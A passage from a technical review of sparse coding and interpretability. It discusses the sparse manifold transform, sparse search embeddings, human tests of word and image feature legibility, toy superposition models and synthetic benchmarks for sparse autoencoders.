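In *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022) removed the need for video and explained the method with a two-dimensional example. The data lie on two spirals wound around each other, so no straight line can separate them.

1. Clustering places K landmarks along the spirals. The code of a point is a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the nearest landmark and 0 for the others.
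2. Adding a little random noise to a point twice gives two new points, which count as neighbours.
3. The method chooses P to bring the codes of neighbours as close together as possible:

minimise over P:  Σ over neighbours i, j of ‖Paᵢ − Paⱼ‖²,  subject to P V Pᵀ = I

Here V is the average of aaᵀ over the data. Without the constraint, the best P would send every point to zero. The constraint requires each new coordinate to have the same average square and each pair of coordinates to be uncorrelated. An eigenvalue calculation gives the solution without gradient descent.

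Since neighbours almost always lie on the same spiral, the coordinates that differ least between neighbours hardly change along a spiral. In the example, the first two are constant on each spiral, and either one is enough to tell the spirals apart. The next two change steadily along the spirals and together preserve a point's position. This works only if the noise is small compared with the gap between the spirals, because otherwise many pairs of neighbours would link one spiral to the other.

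The expansion alone makes the spirals linearly separable, for the same reason as in Dasgupta and Tosh's construction. The second step is linear, so it cannot add separability, but it finds the separation without labels and puts it into a single coordinate. With one labelled point from each spiral, a learner could then classify all the others, whereas a readout of the expanded code would need a labelled example near every landmark.

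#### Results on images

Chen and colleagues applied the transform to whitened 6 × 6 image patches and counted nearby patches of the same image as neighbours. For MNIST handwritten digits, they used the nearest-landmark code with 65,536 atoms. For most of the work on colour photographs, they filled the dictionary with random patches, as Coates and Ng had done, and turned a unit on whenever the cosine similarity between its atom and the patch passed a threshold. The largest such dictionary expanded each patch from 108 numbers to 65,536, which P then reduced to 384. They averaged the patch vectors over small regions to represent the whole image, and classified each test image by the most similar training images.

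Accuracy was 99.3 per cent on MNIST, 81.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On MNIST, accuracy was still 98.8 per cent when P had only four rows, so the patches of handwritten digits seem to lie close to a surface with very few dimensions.

The comparison was with SimCLR and VICReg, two methods that train a deep network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. Chen and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with each method for 1,000 passes through the data. All the methods used mirrored images, and the deep networks also trained on random crops. The table gives accuracy in per cent for different treatments of colour, with the best dictionary for the sparse manifold transform (SMT):

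| Dataset | Colour treatment | SMT | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original colours | 81.1 | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Greyscale only | 78.9 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original and greyscale | 83.2 | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full colour changes | none | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original colours | 53.2 | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Greyscale only | 48.9 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
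| CIFAR-100 | Original and greyscale | 57.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full colour changes | none | 63.7 | 65.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the transform beat the deep networks only with the original colours alone. It was slightly behind on greyscale images and when greyscale versions were added to the colour images. Its best score, 83.2 per cent, was about seven to eight points below the deep networks trained with the full set of colour changes. On CIFAR-100, it led until the deep networks had the full set. Chen and colleagues did not find a straightforward way to add these changes to their method, so the last row for each dataset compares deep networks that use them with a transform that does not.

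The transform's large lead with original colours is probably due as much to the weakness of the deep methods in that setting as to the strength of the transform. A network can match two crops of the same photograph by their overall colour and ignore the shapes, and random colour changes make that shortcut useless. Still, two layers with no gradient training came within a few points of deep networks under several of these conditions. Chen and colleagues did not test the transform on ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs.

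The scores come from comparing images with their nearest neighbours, so they show that images of the same class end up close together, but they do not directly measure linear separability. Chen and colleagues also show dictionary patches with the patches closest to them after the transform. The groups include parts of car wheels and parts of animal faces, which are easier to interpret than oriented edges. But these are four chosen examples, and a person recognises a neighbourhood of atoms in them, not the meaning of one coordinate of β.

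### Sparse embeddings for search

More recent work on useful representations starts from the output of a trained network instead of pixels. Search systems store an embedding of each document or image, a vector of perhaps 2,000 to 8,000 numbers that a network produces so that similar items have similar vectors. Comparing a query with millions of long vectors is slow and takes a lot of memory. A popular solution is Matryoshka representation learning, which trains the network so that the first 8, 16 or 32 numbers of the embedding can also be used alone as a shorter embedding.

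Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, make the vector longer but sparse. Their method, contrastive sparse representation (CSR), leaves the network unchanged and trains a sparse autoencoder on its embeddings. By default, the SAE has four times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions, and it keeps only the 32 largest. For a 2,048-dimensional embedding, that means 32 active latents out of 8,192. The training objective combines three aims:

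- The code should reconstruct the embedding, both with k active latents and, at a lower weight, with 4k, so that one SAE works at several levels of sparsity.
- Latents that have stopped responding to anything should learn to reconstruct what the active ones missed.
- The code of each item should have a larger inner product with itself than with the codes of other items. This is the contrastive part.

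Wen and colleagues report that 4 to 16 active latents can preserve the performance of a much longer dense embedding, while Matryoshka embeddings lose more than 10 per cent at those lengths. They also report that, with the same amount of computation, their method outperforms Matryoshka by 9 per cent on ImageNet classification, 15 per cent on text retrieval and 7 per cent on retrieval between images and captions. Training the SAE on ImageNet took about half an hour on one graphics processor, because the network stays fixed.

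The comparison treats a sparse code with k active latents as equal in speed and memory use to a dense vector of length k. This seems fair for speed, since Wen and colleagues timed both and found them similar. But it somewhat understates the memory a sparse code needs. A dense vector of length 32 contains only 32 numbers, while a sparse code with 32 active latents must also record which latents are active, which takes 13 bits each if there are 8,192 latents.

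Those positions also carry much of the information. With 8,192 latents, there are about 33.5 million ways to choose two active ones, before counting their strengths, whereas a dense vector of length two always uses the same two dimensions.

Searching by inner product is a linear readout. The query's code supplies the weights, and each stored item's score is the weighted sum of the entries in its own code. Wen and colleagues report that the sparse code performs this readout almost as well as the full embedding, and much faster. This fits the expectation that expanding a trained network's activations adds little separability. Here, the expansion keeps the separability that the network already has and makes the search faster.

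#### Down to two active latents

*CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that CSR's accuracy fell sharply with only two or four active latents. About 70 per cent of the latents never responded to any input at k = 4, and about 90 per cent at k = 2. If 90 per cent of 8,192 latents are dead, the number of possible pairs falls from 33.5 million to about 335,000.

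This happens because the reconstruction error corrects only the k latents that an input activates, so a latent that is never among the top k has almost no way to improve. With a very small k, most latents reach this state early in training. Guo and colleagues therefore start with k = 64 and lower it steadily to the target over the first 70 per cent of training. They also replace the contrastive objective with one that uses labels to encourage similar codes for two images of the same class, or for a question and its answer. In the full version, they train the network itself as well as the SAE.

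With these changes, the share of dead latents at k = 2 fell to about 20 per cent. Accuracy at k = 2 rose by 14 per cent on text and 6 per cent on images. Guo and colleagues describe this accuracy as on a par with the older method at k = 8 and with Matryoshka embeddings of length 32. The developers made these measurements themselves. *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of document search, lists both sparse methods among recent work on lighter representations but does not test them independently.

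The improvement at k = 2 depends on labels as well as sparsity. Labels train the SAE to encode the distinctions that the test measures, and with two active latents per item it can encode few others. Guo and colleagues also found that an SAE on top of a fixed network performed worse when it had to handle several kinds of text at once, and that training the whole network reduced the drop in performance. At this level of sparsity, a good code therefore depends on fitting the representation to the task in advance, whereas CSR was originally attractive because it could be used without retraining the network.

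Neither method comes with evidence that a person can interpret its latents. Wen and colleagues cite a theorem that a non-negative contrastive objective has a unique solution with "identifiable and disentangled" features under mild conditions. But they train on that objective together with a reconstruction loss, and the benefit they demonstrate is fewer dead latents, which are latents that never respond. A latent that responds to something is more useful for search than a dead one, even if no one can interpret it.

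## Human judgement of sparse word and image features

The best way to find out whether people can interpret a unit is to ask them, and researchers first did this on a large scale with words. Their usual test is word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of texts into themes. A judge sees five words in random order and has to pick the one that does not belong. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity".

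Four of the five words are those with the highest values on one dimension of a set of word vectors. The fifth, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of the ranking for that dimension but must also be in the top tenth for some other dimension.

A judge who sees no pattern and has to guess will still pick the intruder one time in five. If a judge always finds the intruder after seeing a pattern, a score of 60 per cent means that the judge saw a pattern in only half the dimensions. The other 10 percentage points come from correct guesses on a fifth of the remaining half.

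Agreement between judges also needs to be compared with chance. When three people guess at random among five words, at least two of them agree on 52 per cent of the questions, and all three agree on 4 per cent.

### Sparse word vectors against dense ones

One of the largest reported gains comes from Murphy and colleagues' 2012 study. According to Klindt and colleagues, precision rose from 46 per cent with a 300-dimensional singular value decomposition to 92 per cent with non-negative sparse embedding, a form of sparse coding that allows no negative coefficients.

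Faruqui and colleagues took four published collections of dense word vectors, with 48 to 300 numbers per word. Using sparse coding with an L1 penalty, they expanded each vector to between 500 and 3,000 numbers, more than 90 per cent of them zero. Three judges answered 100 questions about the dense vectors and 100 about the sparse ones. Their average accuracy was 57 per cent for the dense vectors and 71 per cent for the sparse ones, and each judge did better with the sparse ones.

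Agreement between the judges rose from 70 to 77 per cent, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose only from 0.40 to 0.45. These figures are consistent with counting two judges as agreeing when both were right or both were wrong. If so, chance agreement rose from 51 to 59 per cent simply because more answers were right, and the higher agreement adds little to the evidence from accuracy.

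The choice of dimensions may also have favoured the sparse vectors. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each collection. Those 25 made up about half of the dimensions in the shortest dense vectors but less than 1% of those in the longest sparse vectors.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, avoided this problem by choosing dimensions at random. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe and word2vec, two standard methods of making word vectors. Each unit's activation z lies between 0 and 1, and the training objective adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first applies when a unit's average activation over all words exceeds 0.15. A unit could meet that limit by being weakly active for every word, so the second penalty sums z(1 − z), which is zero only when a unit is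 fully on or fully off.

They tested 300 dimensions of each kind of vector, including 1,000-dimensional vectors made with Faruqui and colleagues' method. Three online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

| Vectors | Intruder found | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 23.0% | 22% |
| GloVe, Faruqui and colleagues' method | 28.2% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.4% | 47% |
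| word2vec, original | 26.1% | 18% |
| word2vec, Faruqui and colleagues' method | 41.8% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.8% | 48% |

Faruqui and colleagues' method did much worse here than in their own test, but so did the dense vectors, which fell from 57 per cent to about 25. Random dimensions and different judges probably made the whole test harder, so scores can be compared only within a study.

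The workers also often agreed with each other on the original GloVe vectors, although they found the intruder hardly more often than by guessing. On at least 53 per cent of those questions, two or more workers chose the same wrong word, compared with an expected 42 per cent if they had guessed at random. People can find a pattern in five words that has nothing to do with the dimension, so agreement without accuracy is weak evidence that the dimension is interpretable.

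### Word senses and the police lineup

Many words have several unrelated meanings, so word vectors are a natural place to look for superposition. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argues that the vector for "tie" is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have. In the paper's model of text, a word's vector is a fixed linear map applied to the average of the vectors for the passages containing it. So if three-quarters of the passages use one sense and a quarter use another, the two senses get weights of ¾ and ¼.

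To test this, they chose pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, and learned a vector for that word. For ten pairs, the learned vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted sums.

The vectors for real word senses are unknown, so Arora and colleagues looked for them with K-SVD. They used about 2,000 atoms for 300-dimensional word vectors and represented each word with at most five atoms. The words nearest to an atom suggest its meaning. For "tie", the five atoms were close to "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The last atom is a mistake, and they say such mistakes are common in a word's final one or two atoms. They also left out about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

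They then devised a test called the police lineup. Each question gives a word with several meanings and a list of possible senses, each described by eight related words. For "bat", one description includes "nocturnal" and "cave", another "cricket" and "baseball", and a third "wink" and "eyes". The list also contains senses of other words, such as one described by "court" and "lawyer". The task is to pick out the senses that belong to the given word. The full test covers 200 words with 704 senses.

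When the algorithm picked four senses from a list of 20, it had a precision of 65 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent. Random picks would give a precision of about 18 per cent and a recall of about 20 per cent. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well as the algorithm.

The lineup result is good evidence that word vectors contain information about separate senses. Klindt and colleagues list it as evidence of increased interpretability, but the people in the lineup test never saw the atoms. They took the same test as the algorithm to provide a standard for comparison. The algorithm also used the whole word vector alongside the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to represent every sense separately. The evidence that people can interpret the atoms comes from the lists of neighbouring words.

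Interpretable dimensions did not make this task easier either. When Arora and colleagues started from Murphy and colleagues' sparse vectors instead of their own, precision fell by 25 percentage points and recall by 28.

### Sparsity, non-negativity and width

Compared with dense word vectors, the sparse ones have mostly zero entries, often have no negative entries, and usually have more dimensions. None of these studies asked people to judge vectors that differed in only one of these properties, so estimates of each property's effect on these judgements must rely on less direct comparisons.

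One argument for non-negativity is that people describe things by what they have more than by what they lack. Subramanian and colleagues point out that someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty. Another argument is that when a dimension has negative values, the words at its two ends may have different things in common. However, Faruqui and colleagues gave judges vectors that could have negative entries, and accuracy still rose by 14 points. Arora and colleagues found that most coefficients came out positive without any constraint. Vectors can therefore become somewhat easier to interpret without a non-negativity constraint, although the two largest gains, Murphy and colleagues' and SPINE's, both came from non-negative codes.

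Sparsity does not guarantee legibility, even when combined with non-negativity and a large number of dimensions. In the SPINE experiment, both methods produced 1,000 dimensions, and Subramanian and colleagues describe both as sparse and non-negative, but their legibility scores on GloVe vectors differed by 40 points.

Subramanian and colleagues credit SPINE's success to its neural autoencoder, which can transform the vectors non-linearly, unlike earlier methods based on linear matrix factorisation. The choice of penalties also mattered, since replacing SPINE's two penalties with L1 lowered an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words go together, at the same reconstruction error. They point out that L1 ignores how activity is divided among the units. If one of two units is on for every word and the other is always off, the L1 penalty is the same as when each is on for half the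 words. Only the second arrangement distinguishes any words, and SPINE's limit on average activation rules out the first.

Tuning may also explain part of the gap. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise that automatic measure, which correlates with human judgement. For the rival method, they used the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on a word-similarity task.

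SPINE's dimensions seem to become more coherent as the number of hidden units grows. They were less coherent with 500 units than with 1,000, and more coherent with 2,000 or more, though at that width they were much less useful for other tasks. Subramanian and colleagues note that in the extreme case of a local code, which has one dimension per word, every dimension would be easy to interpret but the vectors would perform much worse.

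Faruqui and colleagues separated the effects of width and sparsity when they measured usefulness. They averaged scores over seven tasks, six of which used logistic regression, a kind of linear readout. The dense vectors scored 71.0. Setting these vectors' middling values to zero and the rest to 1 or −1, without adding dimensions, lowered the score to 69.8, while the wide sparse vectors scored 75.2. With GloVe, performance improved up to ten times the original width and then began to fall. They did not ask human judges about the narrow sparse vectors or the different widths.

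The code that people could interpret more easily was sometimes less useful. On word2vec vectors, judges found the intruder far more often with SPINE than with Faruqui and colleagues' method, but the latter did better on five of Subramanian and colleagues' seven tasks. For example, it correctly sorted 81.5 per cent of messages about IBM and Macintosh computers, compared with 74.4 per cent for SPINE.

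### Choosing between two images

In the standard test for image networks, people choose which of two new images strongly activates a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for the unit before they chose. When the references were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, people were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when the references were natural photographs that strongly activated the unit.

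Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test in 2023 to 720 units from nine networks and found that more capable networks were not necessarily easier to interpret. Their participants saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least. Participants could use the second set to answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the most activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which should carry almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, compared with 83 and 80 per cent in the original test. Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher than ResNet-50, so a difference of a few points in this test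 may have little to do with legibility.

These experiments tested single units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tested whether combinations of units are easier to interpret. They grouped a network's activations with K-means and treated each cluster centre as a direction. They then used another network to judge how similar each direction's five most activating images were. The directions scored higher on average than both the single units and the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Recordings from 449 sites in macaque visual cortex gave a similar result.

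Klindt and colleagues checked the automatic measure against Zimmermann and colleagues' human data, but no one judged these directions by eye in a new experiment. The measure predicted people's choices moderately well for early layers, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse for later layers, so they concentrated on an early one. K-means groups images that the network represents similarly, which may give it an advantage on a measure of similarity. The improvement was largest when the measure compared images by colour and smaller when it used object categories.

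Sets of 128, 256 and 512 directions scored about the same in a layer of 256 units, so changing the directions can improve this measure without any expansion. A change to 256 linearly independent directions is invertible and does not affect linear separability, so legibility can improve with no gain for a linear readout.

### Locating and describing sparse image features

Colin and colleagues also tested sparse codes directly, training sparse autoencoders on six vision networks with ten latents per dimension and 38 active at a time. Participants saw images that activated a latent, with heatmaps marking the relevant regions, and then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. In neither task could participants find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

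On the clicking task, where chance is 50, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, to 86 for a network trained on labelled ones. All four general-purpose networks scored below the labelled-image network of the same size. Scores did not correlate with performance on any of the other tasks in the study, although six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Colin and colleagues did not test the networks' original units in the same way, so the experiment compares sparse features across networks but does not measure what sparse coding adds.

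People's confidence that they understood a feature was a poor guide to whether their descriptions of it would agree. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but those descriptions agreed least with one another.

### Weak activations, context and use

A word-intrusion question tests only the words that activate a dimension most strongly. SPINE's limit on average activation allows a dimension to be fully active for 15 per cent of the 15,000 training words, or 2,250 words, and the judges saw four of them. A dimension could pass with four words about ships even if most of the other 2,246 had nothing to do with ships.

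Klindt and colleagues used their automatic judge to repeat the two-image task with images that activated each unit less strongly. Accuracy fell for both units and directions but remained higher for directions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies the intruder test to language-model latents at ten levels of activation, with a language model as the judge. It also shows the judge whole passages instead of single words, because many latents respond to several words in the same passage.

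An intruder from a related topic is harder to spot than one from a distant topic, and a hint can supply a pattern that judges would not find in the words alone. In *Word Equations* (2020), some judges saw a label for the dimension along with the five words. With this hint, they found the intruder significantly more often than with a sparse-coding baseline (p = 0.00055). But recognising that words fit a label is easier than working out what they have in common.

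Finally, a person can understand a dimension that the original model does not use. SPINE's dimensions come from an autoencoder trained on finished word vectors, so they played no part in making those vectors. Colin and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing latents that contributed strongly to a linear classifier's decisions, but they had trained that classifier themselves on top of the network. Klindt and colleagues found that directions also scored higher than single units in untrained networks. Those networks had not learned to use any direction, so the higher scores must have come from the images and the network's architecture.

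## Controlled experiments where the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so a unit that is easy to describe may still match none of them. Researchers can check units against a known answer by generating data from features they have chosen, or by studying networks that play board games, where the moves so far determine what is on every square.

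### Squeezing features through too few units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass n features through m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature i. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which reuses the model, describes the inputs as sparse, with the strengths of active features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues also made some features more important than others by giving errors on those features more weight in training.

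The network's output for feature i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum in the middle is interference from other features. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but then the network can store only m features.

A network with two hidden units stored more of its five features as they became sparser. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

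A smaller case, with two equally important features and one hidden unit, shows why sparsity has this effect. Each feature is active with probability p. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output the average value of the other, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. It could also store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with strength x, the values before the ReLU are x and −x, so the output is correct. Errors occur only when both features are active, and the expected squared error is p²/3.

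| Probability p that a feature is active | Error when storing one feature | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both becomes better once p falls below 4/7. The two arrangements are quite different, so the best one changes suddenly at that point. Elhage and colleagues found such sudden changes in their trained networks and call them phase changes.

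### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart. Unit vectors in these directions have inner products of 0.31 and −0.81, respectively. The ReLU removes negative interference, but each feature still causes positive interference in its two neighbours.

A negative constant b reduces this false activity. If each direction has a squared length of 1.2 and every entry of b is −0.2, the output is (1, 0.17, 0, 0, 0.17) when only the first feature is active at full strength. At half strength, the output is (0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has no false activity but is slightly below the correct value of 0.5 for the first feature.

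Averaged over all strengths, the squared error for a feature that appears alone is about 0.018, compared with 0.33 for a feature the network doesn't store. If features always appeared alone, the pentagon would have much lower error than storing four features and losing the fifth.

The network does badly when features appear together. If the first and third features are both at full strength, the output is (0.03, 0.54, 0.03, 0, 0). Both features almost vanish and the second appears instead, because the sum of the first and third directions points along the second. The three atoms in the plane had the same ambiguity. Two or more of the five features are active in 26 per cent of inputs at 80 per cent sparsity, but in only 8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity, which helps explain why the pentagon appears only at the higher sparsity.

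### Polygons and polytopes

Larger toy networks divided their features into groups with regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedrons and pentagons. An opposite pair stores two features in one dimension, a triangle three in two dimensions, and a tetrahedron four in three. In these three shapes, every inner product between different directions is negative, so a feature that appears alone causes no errors. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, so a network can store at most 2m features without positive inner products. A network that stores five features in two dimensions exceeds this limit, so some of its inner products must be positive.

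The hidden units of such a network are polysemantic, but the particular mixtures of features they respond to are arbitrary. Rotating all five directions of the pentagon together changes these mixtures but leaves WᵀW, and therefore the network's outputs, exactly the same. To understand what the network stores, a person needs to know the five directions, and inspecting the two hidden units one at a time will not reveal them.

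### Undoing superposition with a sparse autoencoder

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a sparse autoencoder could find such directions. They generated 256-dimensional data from 512 random directions, with only a few active at a time. Some directions were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. They trained the autoencoder only on the resulting sums.

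The recovery score was the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any learned atom, averaged over the true directions. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, while 512 random atoms would score about 0.2. The SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly when it had enough latents and a well-chosen L1 penalty, but not when the penalty was badly chosen. Researchers working on a real network don't know the true directions, so they can't use them to choose the penalty.

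### Guessing how many features are active

TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents for each input instead of using an L1 penalty. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when K is wrong. They placed 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs had three active features and half had twenty, so each feature was active in about 9 per cent of inputs. Every SAE had 8,192 latents.

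Their own method, group bias adaptation, controls how often each latent fires. It divides the latents into groups with different target rates. During training, it lowers the constant of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the constant of any latent that almost never fires. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity with it above a threshold:

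| Method | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| Group bias adaptation, wide range of targets | 100% | 100% |
| Group bias adaptation, misspecified targets | 3.9% | 38.3% |

Raising K from 20 to 50 reduces the number of recovered features from 126 to 30 at the stricter threshold, but only from 128 to 121 at 0.8. Most features therefore still have a latent that points roughly the right way at K = 50, since the closest of 8,192 random directions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.55. However, the learned directions also contain other components. At a similarity of 0.8, 36 per cent of a latent's squared length lies outside the true direction.

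Inputs had 11.5 active features on average, fewer than every value of K tested, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when K is too low. TopK also did well when all inputs had the same number of active features. In the paper's preprint, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) put 4,096 features in 128 dimensions with three active in each input, and TopK recovered about as many features as the new method.

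Group bias adaptation also makes an assumption about the data, since it works only if the true feature rates fall within its range of target rates. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), the misspecified version had targets between 0.001 and 0.01, well below the true rate of 0.09, and recovered five of 128 features. The successful version had targets from 0.001 to 0.5, a range that is easier to choose in advance than a single value of K.

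This measure of recovery also does not account for whether a latent fires at the right times, or what the thousands of other latents do. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) scores direction and firing separately. A latent passes on direction if its cosine similarity is at least 0.9, and on firing if its F1 score is at least 0.8.

### Sixteen thousand features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. A few features are common and most are rare. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature, such as "dog", can be active only if a more general one, such as "animal", is active too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than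 the model has features.

Each latent was scored as a detector for the true feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents are trained to reconstruct the input without the others, had the highest average F1 score, about 0.88. When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs detected more of the features' true occurrences but also produced more false alarms.

Linear probes trained with the correct labels on the original 768 dimensions averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could detect these features very well without any expansion. The SAE's possible advantage is that it finds features without labels. Its detectors were less accurate on this test, although the SAE and probe scores don't cover exactly the same features.

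Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the true features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data badly. SAEs that choose their latents by matching pursuit reconstructed it best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data even better, but their latents matched the true features less well. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, which gives a step-by-step search more ways to fit an input using the wrong latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another synthetic test, in which three of four SAE types explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

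Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is how SAEs are designed and trained, since every feature in their data is a direction. That conclusion needs some qualification, because 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features separately, and a narrow SAE can lower its squared error by mixing features that occur together. They regard this as the problem that a better SAE should solve, but their result doesn't show how much of the shortfall would remain if the SAE were wide enough.

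### Chess and Othello

In board games, researchers can compare what a network has learned from sequences of moves with the known board position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. A non-linear probe could read the position from its activations, but a linear probe for black and white pieces did much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked very well if the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move.

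Both sets of labels describe the same board, but converting one to the other requires tracking whose turn it is and swapping the labels on every second move. This is an XOR task, which a linear readout can't perform. We can therefore know the position without knowing which features a network uses to represent it, and a good SAE could fail a test that uses the wrong labels.

Karvonen and colleagues used chess and Othello to score SAEs in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024). They tested whether SAE latents detect properties of the board, including simple facts such as "there is a knight on F3". For chess, 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 facts of this type. One score, coverage, finds the highest F1 score any latent achieves for each property, then averages these across properties. The other measures how well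 a person could reconstruct the whole board using only latents that fire almost exclusively when a particular property is present.

SAEs trained on the game-playing networks scored far better than SAEs trained on randomly initialised ones, so the game-playing networks had learned much of what their SAEs found. The SAEs for the trained networks still scored lower than linear probes trained on the correct board states. The probes show that information about the board was present in a linear form and that the SAEs had failed to isolate some of it.

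A low coverage score can also occur because latents are more specific than the board facts they are scored against. A latent for "knight on F3 with the king still on its starting square" might match something the network uses, but it would miss many positions with a knight on F3. Board reconstruction penalises such latents less, because several of them can together cover one fact.

### Days of the week on a circle

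So far each true feature has been either a single direction or a yes-or-no fact. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the results with PCA. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another.

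The evidence for a circular feature is the order of the points around the circle. A circle alone is not enough, because seven unrelated features that never occur together could also form a heptagon, just as five formed a pentagon in the toy model. Ignoring rotation and reflection, seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, and twelve in almost 20 million. The days could conceivably fall in calendar order by chance, especially if researchers search many groups of atoms, but this is very unlikely for the months.

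Engels and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing an activation's position on the circle changed the model's answer accordingly, so the models seem to use the circle for this kind of arithmetic.

An SAE can reconstruct such a circle without making it visible. With non-negative coefficients, seven atoms can represent each day with one active latent, while three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can represent every point on the circle with at most two active latents. The seven latents would be easy to label "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, but a person would have to look at the atoms together to see that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

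### The geometry each type of SAE assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how features are arranged. They examine which inputs activate each latent. In an SAE with ReLU latents, these are all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable from the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the k largest to be active, so the inputs that activate it form a set shaped like a group of pyramids. This favours concepts that differ in angle.

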